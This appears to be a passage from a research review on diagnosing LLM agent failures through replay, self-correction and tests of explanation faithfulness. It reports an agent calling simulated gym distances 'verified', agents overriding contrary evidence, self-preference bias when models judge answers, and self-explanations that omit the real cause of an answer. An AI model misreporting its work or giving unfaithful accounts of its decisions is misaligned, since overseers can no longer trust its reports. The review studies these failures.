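Even a change that reliably makes a failed run succeed may not correct the original error. The sales agent could avoid its currency mistake by asking the accounting department for a finished total. The report would then be right, but the agent would still believe the file is in euros. Canale and Soulis therefore say their score measures an effective intervention, which may not target the earliest cause.

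A long failed session can often be fixed in more than one place. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 GAIA failures from Who&When and considered the human label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors. In one session, the agents looked for a web page first by scrolling and then by using a calendar. Correcting either attempt might have made the session succeed, although the two errors were unrelated.

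Re-running from an early step can also mislead, because the agent makes all its later decisions again. Suppose the sales agent's mistake was to skip the currency heading, which it does in half of its runs. If a developer re-runs the task from any earlier step, about half the runs will succeed, even if that step was harmless.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) chooses the latest step at which making the decision again still clearly changes the outcome. This is close to Chen and colleagues' definition of the decisive step as the point where failure becomes inevitable. That step is the agent's last chance to recover, but the agent may have formed a false belief much earlier.

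### When two beliefs are false

Suppose that the sales file is current but its amounts are in dollars (b2 is false), and that the upload left the old page in place (b3 is false). Replay with one correction at a time gives these results:

| Beliefs corrected | Total | Published page | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | wrong | old | fails |
| b2 only | right | old | fails |
| b3 only | wrong | new | fails |
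| b2 and b3 | right | new | succeeds |

If the developer records only whether the report succeeds, each correction seems useless on its own, because no single change turns the failure into a success. Under Xia and colleagues' definition, this run therefore has no decisive step. CausalFlow would give both steps a score of 0.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. As with the forest fire, the failure has two causes, each sufficient by itself. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 theory of *actual causation* (what caused a particular event) handles this by testing a belief under changed circumstances. With b3 corrected, the report fails if b2 is false and succeeds if b2 is corrected, so b2 is a cause. Reversing the roles makes b3 a cause too. Halpern's 2015 definition instead counts the pair as the cause. Both versions require a run in which b2 and b3 are corrected together. CausalFlow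 draws on the 2005 theory but changes only one step at a time, so it leaves out the part that handles overdetermination.

Checking each symptom separately helps in this example, because correcting b2 fixes the total and correcting b3 fixes the page. DoVer's milestones could detect this partial progress in each run and mark both guesses as partially validated. But if the file were both stale and in dollars, correcting only one error would still leave the total wrong, and DoVer could then mark a correct but incomplete guess as refuted.

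The number of joint tests grows quickly. The table compares the four sales beliefs with a run of 66 steps, the average length of the failures in ReplayRCA:

| Number of changes made together | Tests for 4 beliefs | Tests for 66 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 66 |
| Two | 6 | 2,145 |
| Three | 4 | 45,760 |
| Any number | 15 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ |

Each test also needs several runs, and a developer who isn't sure of the right correction has to try different combinations of corrections.

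Model-based diagnosis can narrow the search. The two symptoms in the sales report leave only {b1} and {b2, b3} as minimal diagnoses, so the developer could start with two tests instead of 15. The developer could also correct all four beliefs first. If the report then succeeds, the developer restores the original beliefs one at a time and keeps a correction only if the report fails without it. This method takes five tests and ends with {b2, b3}. It works only if the developer knows the true value of each belief, the results don't vary between runs, and no correction interferes with another.

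Shah divides responsibility between steps with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory. The method starts from a run in which the agent makes every decision afresh, then restores the original decisions one at a time and measures how much each raises the chance of failure. It averages each decision's effect over all possible orders. In the sales example, whichever error is restored first causes the failure and the other adds nothing, so b2 and b3 each receive half the responsibility.

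However, two errors that cause a failure only in combination also receive half each, and correcting either one would be enough, whereas the sales agent has to correct both. The shares therefore show which beliefs were involved but not how many need correcting. Exact Shapley values can require an exponential number of tests, so Shah estimates them from a sample. On an artificial three-step example in which two errors jointly caused the failure, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and roughly 0. Their sum of 0.909 was close to the correct 0.91, but this example was far simpler than a real agent's run.

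### Testing whether the error recurs

An investigator can test the suspected belief on new tasks instead of re-running the failed one. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically. For each failure, a language model records what the agent did wrong, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done. It then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected condition but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format.

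For the sales agent, the condition might be "the currency appears only in a column heading". Sibling tasks could involve travel expenses in pounds or a database of invoices in yen. ProbeAgent checks that each new task has a working solution and that an agent that does nothing would fail it. It then runs the same agent on the task, and a language model judges whether the same error occurs.

When at least three siblings are tested, ProbeAgent classifies the error as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of them, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs. It treats anything in between as weak evidence. With fewer than three siblings, the explanation remains unverified.

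Huang and colleagues tested 22 agent configurations built from 15 models and seven harnesses. They collected 1,244 failures in 347 generated environments, counting each diagnosed error separately, and grouped them under 536 descriptions. One description covers agents that plan a necessary tool call but never make it. Human annotators accepted 90 per cent of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83 per cent of similar but wrong ones. These figures show that the descriptions fit the errors, but they don't show that the suspected conditions caused them.

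Unlike repeated runs of one task, sibling tasks can reveal a belief that the agent holds in every run. If an agent always assumes euros, making the same mistake on tasks in pounds and yen would expose the assumption. This evidence is still indirect, since the agent may tend to assume euros but have failed this time because of a stale file. ProbeAgent's rule also doesn't require a comparison with tasks that lack the suspected condition, so an error that the agent makes everywhere could pass the test.

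The rule is also fairly lenient. ProbeAgent runs each task three times and counts an error as recurring in that task if it appears in any run. An error with a 30 per cent chance of appearing in each run would be counted in about 66 per cent of tasks, close to the two-thirds threshold.

### Restoring the original situation

A replay tests the original failure only if it starts from the same situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a snapshot can look perfect and still be incomplete. They used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by querying tools. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any differences had to come from the environment. The tools failed at random in either 5 or 20 per cent of calls.

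The researchers saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies of each state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The cause was the random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers that determines when a tool fails. The snapshot didn't record the original run's position in this sequence, so all five copies resumed from the same wrong place. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, the copies matched the original in all 24 states at both failure rates.

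Agreement among copies is therefore not enough, so a developer should also compare an unchanged copy with the original run. Checking only the final result can miss differences between them. In this experiment, the final grade never differed because the script retried failed calls until they worked. The study didn't measure whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour.

Comparing two copies from the same snapshot can still show what a change does, though the result may not apply exactly to the run that failed. For example, if the upload timed out in every copy but not in the original, the developer would be testing the currency belief in a slightly different situation.

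The language model may also be impossible to replay exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four repeats they could compare produced the same output. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeats produced the same output. A developer using a hosted model usually has to compare success rates over many runs.

### When the damage is already done

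Correcting a belief in the agent's notes doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose the developer corrects b3 to "an upload adds a second page" only after the upload. Last month's page is still on the website. If the agent doesn't remove it, the report fails again, and the developer may wrongly conclude that b3 didn't matter.

Pakhomov and colleagues measured how an agent's record and the state of the world interact. They took 319 situations from AgentCE-Bench in which an agent had entered a wrong value in the grid. They left that value in place, changed only the record, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured how many of the next two or three squares needing work ended up correct:

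| Record shown to the agent | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Original record | 50% |
| Original record with a neutral note | 51% |
| Original record with a note giving the error and the right value | 66% |
| Record rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The last two records contain the same correct value, but the agent can learn that the grid is still wrong only from the truthful note. In the rewritten record, the work looks finished. The wrong value is also hidden, and the right one appears as the agent's own action instead of a user's message, so the difference may not be due entirely to truthfulness.

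A second experiment varied the world as well as the record. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They kept or undid the change, and showed the agent a receipt reporting either success or failure. The same two models then completed the task at these rates:

| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present |
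|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the agents did better with the true receipt. A false report of failure often made Claude Sonnet 5 repeat work. In tasks where the original step had added a database record, the model added the same record again in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent when the receipt correctly reported success.

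Such mismatches also occur when no experimenter introduces them. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of the AgentCE-Bench runs that supplied the situations. In 393 of those runs, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed.

A developer diagnosing a failure should decide which effect of the belief to measure. If the developer edits the agent's record of the belief after the damage is done, the replay shows how the belief affects the rest of the run, given that damage. To measure the belief's whole effect, the developer has to start the replay before the agent acts on the belief, or undo the damage as well as edit the record.

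### When replay is impossible or too costly

Many failed runs can't be replayed from their logs. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs for DoVer because the logs contain the agents' messages but not enough information to restore the session. They had to rerun the tasks and save the state at every step. Adding a way to save and restore state to an existing agent system took considerable engineering work.

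Real actions are even harder to reverse. A developer can restore a test website, but can't unsend an email to a client or undo what the client did after reading it. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. Simulation is safer, but the diagnosis then depends on how closely the simulation matches the real system.

Another obstacle is the number of runs required. Testing each step of a 66-step run five times with a correction and five times without one would take 660 partial runs, before testing any combinations of steps. *HPFA* reduces the number by first finding a successful run of the same task, then testing only the steps where the failed run differs from it. If the agent succeeds one time in five, it needs about five attempts on average to produce a successful run. If it always fails, this method can't be used.

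Replay also requires a way to recognise success, so the test oracle problem arises again. For a task such as writing a market analysis, a language model might have to judge whether the new version is better, and if it judges wrongly, a harmless belief could look like the cause.

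## Do agents notice and correct their own wrong beliefs?

Agents correct many of their own mistakes, mainly those whose effects they can see immediately. But in failed runs, they have often kept a false belief despite seeing evidence against it during the run. Failure attribution and counterfactual replay usually rely on an outside judge who already knows that the run failed, whereas an agent has to notice the problem itself while still working on the task.

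### Evidence that agents leave unused

The most detailed evidence comes from the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated. Six multi-agent systems produced these runs, but 88 came from two of them, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. It recorded the earliest error that contributed to the failure, the later steps that reused this error, any observation that contradicted it, and whether an agent noticed and responded.

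Most errors occurred early in the run. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median origin step, where the error began, came 18 per cent of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after a further 67 per cent of the run. In a 30-step run, the error would occur at about step 5 and the symptom would appear at about step 25. In the 37 runs where the origin step came before the decisive step marked by human experts, the median gap was three steps. In the 11 runs where it came later, the agents had mostly repaired the mistake the experts marked, and a different mistake caused the failure.

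In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In nearly half of those, the evidence was already there when the error entered. The agents treated it as follows:

| Evidence against the error | Runs |
|---|---|
| None before the failure | 27 |
| In an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent mentioned it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
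| An agent acted on it, but the run still failed | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |

The agents ignored or overrode the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs, or 88 per cent. In one of those runs, an agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

### New plans that keep the old belief

Noticing a problem was not enough to correct it. Something flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31 per cent). The agent that had made the error or the orchestrator directing it did so in 17, a tool or a verifier in nine, and another agent in three. In 14 more runs, an agent only expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

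The new plans typically still relied on the false belief. Suppose the sales agent sees that its total doesn't match the ledger. It might add up the column again, then reload the file, then rewrite the code that does the sum. If it still wrongly assumes the amounts are in euros, all three attempts will give the same wrong total. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected such loops using its progress log, but detecting them didn't end them.

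Going back to an earlier point often wouldn't have helped either. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

These figures have several limits besides the lack of a human check on Claude's annotations. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 records. The step it marked as the origin was within one step of the human label in 59 per cent of the Who&When runs, which is some reassurance, though Claude and the human annotators were answering different questions. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the agents are much weaker than current ones. Claude also read each run with the whole log in view, so the evidence may have looked more obvious to it than to an agent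 in the middle of the task.

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 per cent of the runs, but they didn't test this. Canale and Soulis tested a similar idea in the simulated back office they built for ReplayRCA. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a supervising model saw the run so far and could replace one action. It didn't know whether the run would fail. Each of the five supervising models intervened in at least 59 of the 62 runs heading for failure, and in one to eight of the 25 heading for success. On the failing runs, they raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points.

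Recent models can therefore often catch a mistake during a run if something prompts them to check. But a model that is good at explaining a failure afterward won't necessarily be good at catching mistakes during a run. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it read the completed run and knew the run had failed, but by only 31 points as a live supervisor. As a supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two roles.

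### Errors that agents do correct

A collection of failed runs leaves out the runs in which agents noticed an error and recovered. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, looked at successful and failed runs together. They collected 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs, and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the annotations and three researchers checked every one. The agents corrected 725 of the errors, or 52 per cent, without outside help:

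| Model | Tasks | Errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 33% |

The first three models worked on the same set of tasks, so the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably reflects a real improvement. GPT-5 worked on different tasks and ran in different software, so its lower figure is weak evidence about the model itself.

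When agents did recover, they usually did so quickly, in a median of two steps on the desktop and browser tasks. One agent typed the airport code "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. The screen shows such an error immediately, but if the sales agent reads dollars as euros, nothing looks wrong until somebody compares the total with the ledger. This difference in how visible the errors are may explain much of the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results, as may the fact that they chose only failed runs.

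An agent can also correct an error without diagnosing it. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no point at which the agent recognised the error. It carried on with the task until the problem was gone. Correcting only some of the errors seems to have achieved little. Among runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60 per cent of runs where they corrected every error, 18 per cent where they corrected only some, and 21 per cent where they corrected none.

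Duan and colleagues found that after recovering from one error, an agent corrected 76 per cent of later errors of the same type, compared with 48 per cent of errors of other types. They suggest that agents learn from their recoveries. But some types of error are easier to correct than others, and an agent that has recovered from an easy one will probably do so again, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents learned.

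### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

Early research cast doubt on whether language models could correct themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that asking a model to review its reasoning without outside information often failed to improve its answers and sometimes made them worse. Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models could repair a mistake if told where it was but couldn't find it themselves, and finding the mistake is the essential part of an agent's diagnosis of its own beliefs.

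These results don't show whether the models lacked the knowledge to see the mistake or had it and didn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error, in the simplest case "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 open models not specially trained in reasoning were 64.5 per cent less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own answer. They could recognise the error, but often continued from it when it seemed to be their own.

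Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89 per cent. Tsui traces the gap to training data. Ordinary training examples rarely show a wrong step followed by a correction, but examples produced by *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, often do. Reasoning models showed little or no gap. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without this kind of reasoning, overcame the planted errors 84 per cent of the time with it and 12 per cent without it.

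The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Reasoning models do correct their own work unaided, at least on problems where they can recompute the answer. However, most of the errors Tsui tested were planted. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if someone else had made them. The models caught only 4 to 11 per cent. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest, whoever they were attributed to.

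### The same claim under a different label

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how the apparent source of a claim affects whether a model corrects it. They planted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's reasoning and kept the cases in which the model did not correct it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In one condition, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the others, the model also received it word for word as a user message, a tool output or a memory entry.

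A second language model judged whether the model had explicitly identified the claim as wrong. There were 30 problems for each combination of model and task. These are the percentages for six of the 12 combinations:

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Tool | User | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 3 | 60 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 27 | 93 | 77 |
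| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 87 | 90 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77 | 80 | 93 | 93 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label produced a statistically significant improvement. The best label in each of these raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

The models could evidently check these claims, so their failures had another cause. Repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised its detection rate by only 7 points. Qwen did worse with a general warning. When Chen and colleagues told it that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, it named the planted error in none of the 30 problems. They conclude that a model has trouble singling out one statement in its own reasoning as something it can reject.

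Whether a model rejects a claim depends on the claim's particular label as well as on whether it comes from outside, so the results don't fully support the idea that models trust a belief because it is their own. Llama almost never rejected the arithmetic claim when it came from a tool, which is just as external as a user. Placing the claim in a block of system text with a meaningless name raised Qwen's rejection rate to 30 per cent, about the same as putting brackets around it, while naming the block "memory" raised it to 70 per cent. Moreover, the experimenters had written the claims they presented as the models' own.

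Naming the error also did little to improve the final answer. Qwen and Llama reached the right answer in 70 to 77 per cent of the arithmetic problems when the false claim stayed in their reasoning, because they silently recalculated it, and no label changed this rate significantly. Silent correction is good enough in a short problem, but in a long run the claim may also be in the agent's notes or in a message to another agent, where it will stay unless the agent identifies it.

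The sales agent would also face a harder task in a full run, because it has at least four beliefs and doesn't know which to question. Chen and colleagues knew which claim was wrong and presented only that one again. The agent could relabel all its beliefs as memory entries, but the main experiment relabelled only false claims, so it doesn't show how often a model would reject a true one. The effect also depends on the instructions. Qwen adopted a false memory entry in 3 per cent of cases by default, but in 70 per cent when told to treat the memory as true without checking. An agent instructed to rely on its memory could therefore lose the benefit entirely.

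### Learning from a failed run

An agent can review a run after learning its outcome. In Reflexion, a method Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent attempts a task and receives feedback on the result. If it failed, it writes a short critique of what went wrong, stores it in memory and tries again. Unlike the models that reviewed their reasoning unaided, this agent is told that there was an error. But a later success doesn't show that the critique was right, because the retry may have succeeded by luck.

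Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of such reflections directly in *BenchTrace*. They collected 1,821 recorded runs from six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores and travel planning. Two language models annotated the main failures in each run, and a human expert settled their disagreements. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B three questions about each run: whether it contained a failure worth addressing, which steps the failure occurred at, and what caused it.

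GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each answered the first question correctly for about 94 per cent of the runs, but got all three answers right for fewer than 30 per cent. They most often got the cause wrong. Even when they received the correct steps, a language-model judge gave their descriptions of the underlying failure average scores of 0.75 out of 1 for GPT-4.1 and 0.60 for Qwen3-32B.

Another part of BenchTrace tests whether reflecting on a failure helps an agent avoid it later. The agent first reflects on a recorded run that contains a certain failure. It then takes over another run just before the same kind of failure would occur. For failures confined to a single step, the results were:

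| Reflection | Failure avoided, if correct | Failure avoided, otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 35% | 40% |
| Right steps and right cause | 49% | 37% |

Agents that found the right steps but not the cause did slightly worse than the rest. This supports the distinction between locating a faulty step and finding the belief behind it. If the sales agent concludes only that "adding up the amounts went wrong", it may check its arithmetic more carefully next time and still ignore the currency. These figures are correlations, though, and failures whose causes are easier to identify may also be easier to avoid.

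Reflexion brought little improvement here. With Qwen3-32B, it avoided the failure in 32 per cent of the text-adventure tests, compared with 30 per cent for an agent that kept no lessons. In web shopping it did worse than that agent, avoiding the failure in 54 per cent of tests compared with 58. Agents also tended to forget a lesson when they had to process nine unrelated runs before the test. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B are well behind current models, which would probably write better reflections. The recorded runs came from various agents, so the test measures how well a model diagnoses failures in general rather than its own.

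### A model's own errors and another model's

A direct comparison would give a model failed runs of its own and of other models, hide which model produced each run, and measure how accurately it finds the causes in each group. No published study seems to have done this for complete agent runs. ReplayRCA comes close by accident, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, its second-best live supervisor, had also produced some of the failed runs. However, Canale and Soulis don't report its results on those runs separately.

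The closest available comparison concerns single answers to questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six open models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model gave each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of the other models. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own.

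The models were not told which answers were theirs, so the preference probably comes from shared weaknesses. When they answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79 per cent of the time. If the sales agent tends to overlook currency headings, it may overlook them again when it reviews its work, however the belief is labelled.

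Other comparisons suggest that how hard an error is to spot matters, as well as who made it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's answers to hard mathematics problems. Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch for both Gemini and GPT-5. All three models found it easiest to spot the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. In programming, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate their own code as more correct when they review it in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one, and that more reasoning doesn't reliably remove this bias.

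Training can improve self-diagnosis. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to list the errors in their own finished runs, using GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses as examples. For each error, the model had to name the step and quote from it exactly, so a program could reject entries with invented evidence. The method then ranked the steps by how much blame they received. On household tasks, its average score for placing the decisive step near the top was 0.49, where 1 means always first and a random order scores 0.27. A language model had chosen the decisive steps, and the researchers didn't test the trained models on other models' runs.

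Jin and colleagues got better results on the medical questions by having the model check something narrower than "is this answer correct?" The model compared its answer with an alternative and worked out what visible detail would distinguish them. It then looked for that detail in a fresh context, without seeing either answer. This caught 24 per cent of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 12 per cent of the correct ones. Similarly, the sales agent could read out the currency in the column heading instead of asking itself whether the report is right.

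## Are agents' explanations of their failures faithful?

Language models' explanations of their own behaviour contain information about how the models make decisions, but the explanations are not reliable enough to identify the cause of a particular failure. To test whether explanations are faithful, researchers plant a cause for the model's behaviour, edit the model's reasoning, or check whether an explanation helps predict what the model does next. Most of these experiments use single answers, and very few use agents' failed runs.

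### Why a convincing account can be wrong

Suppose the sales agent has published a wrong total and the user asks why. To answer, the model runs a new computation over the conversation, which now includes its mistake and the user's question, and writes a reply that fits. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that this computation is not guaranteed to use the information that drove the original decision. The model could instead infer a likely explanation from the mistake, such as "I assumed the amounts were in euros", which any reader of the log could have guessed.

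Researchers disagree about how much access a model has to the processes behind its earlier decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) points out that a model reporting on its own answer can draw on the activations it computed while producing that answer. These activations make a faithful account possible, but the model may not use them. In a long run, some of the information may also be gone if the harness shortened the context before anyone asked for an explanation.

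Training encourages models to be convincing more than to be faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that developers optimise models for coherent, helpful responses, and that models tend to agree with their users. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds that standard training rewards models for accurate statements about the outside world, but not for accurate statements about themselves.

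A classical belief-desire-intention agent doesn't have this problem, because a program can read its explanation from the stored beliefs, goals and preferences that determined the action. The program can also answer narrower questions, such as why the agent in Winikoff's coffee example fetched its own staff card instead of a colleague's. The answer then includes only that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

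If such an agent acts on a false stored belief, the belief will appear in its explanation, where a person or program can check it. But a faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful. Winikoff tested these explanations on people and found no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

### Cues that explanations leave out

One way to test an explanation is to plant a cause with a measurable effect and see whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this test and found that cues in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning.

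Eftekharizadeh repeated the test on 2,116 multiple-choice questions, adding a sentence that said an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three small models chose that option about 22 per cent of the time without the sentence and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. Eftekharizadeh then asked these models and a fourth why they had chosen it. Three of the four attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 6.4 per cent.

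These explanations left out a major cause, but the omission doesn't show what happened inside the model. The model may have ignored the cue when it wrote the explanation, or used the cue without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the models' activations, but the results were inconclusive.

Mentioning the cue doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, included cases in which the model would have given the same answer without the cue. Some cases concerned personal disputes in which the user gave an opinion about who was at fault. Others were exam questions with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often an explanation attributed the answer to the cue, in percentages:

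| Source of the explanation | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 61 | 31 | 70 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading Qwen's transcript | 100 | 100 | 91 | 36 |

Opus's explanations cited the user's opinion as the cause every time. Each would have sounded convincing, but they were no better than chance at showing when the opinion mattered. Because they never left the opinion out, Opus would have received a perfect score in a study that counted only omissions.

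### Editing the reasoning

Another test changes the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut such reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it changed, the model was using the text; otherwise, the model may have reached the answer in some other way. The answer didn't change with the planted claim "5 × 16 = 96" mentioned earlier, so a reader who took the models' reasoning literally would have misunderstood how they got their answers.

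A developer could test the sales agent similarly by changing "euros" to "dollars" in its plan and seeing whether it converts the amounts. This would show whether the agent acts on its written plan, but not whether the plan contains everything that influenced the agent, because the developer can't edit a belief that the agent never wrote down.

Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons why edits to a model's input can mislead researchers. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a changed answer could be chance. Its answer may also change because of a trivial detail, such as a missing comma, rather than the content of the edit. And it may not need the part of the input that the researchers removed. Some models still label a text as positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses a feeling.

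Researchers can manage the first two problems by repeating each test many times and including harmless edits for comparison, like the placebo runs in counterfactual replay. The third is harder to interpret because, if the answer stays the same after its supposed reason is removed, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may have fallen back on something else it knew.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

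A faithful explanation should also help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues used it to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other models then predict, with and without the explanation, how it will answer for a second patient who differs in at most two features.

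Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11.0 per cent for the worst model to 36.5 per cent for the best. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

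This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Explanations that were only reasonable guesses based on the answer shouldn't have had this advantage.

But about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it avoided active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve and killed the men again, so the principle it had given doesn't account for its choices. Some of these mismatches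 may be random, since each model answered each case only once, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

### Testing explanations of unusual behaviour

Explanations were less helpful when Karvonen and colleagues tested them on unexpected behaviour. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. It works in four steps:

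1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

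One investigation concerned Gemma-3-27B's false belief about a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". When asked to explain a script containing the function, the model claimed that it returns numbers from 2 to 9 for certain inputs, but the actual range is 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

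In further experiments, the mistake remained when the agent removed the rest of the script, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. It also remained in 73 per cent of responses when a comment explained what the parameters did. The parameter names had apparently led Gemma to expect a range from "min" to "max", even though it traced the arithmetic correctly.

CHIVE also tests explanations, using questions about whether a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The correct answers come from these measured effects, so they don't depend on whether the agent's explanation was right.

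The models' ordinary explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five predictor models answer these questions. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to give fuller explanations, using CHIVE's reports as examples. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Tools that read a model's activations didn't help either. Accuracy here is measured by *AUROC*, the probability that a method scores a random true case higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 on Gemma's behaviour when it read only the transcript, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one of three such tools. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues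 therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

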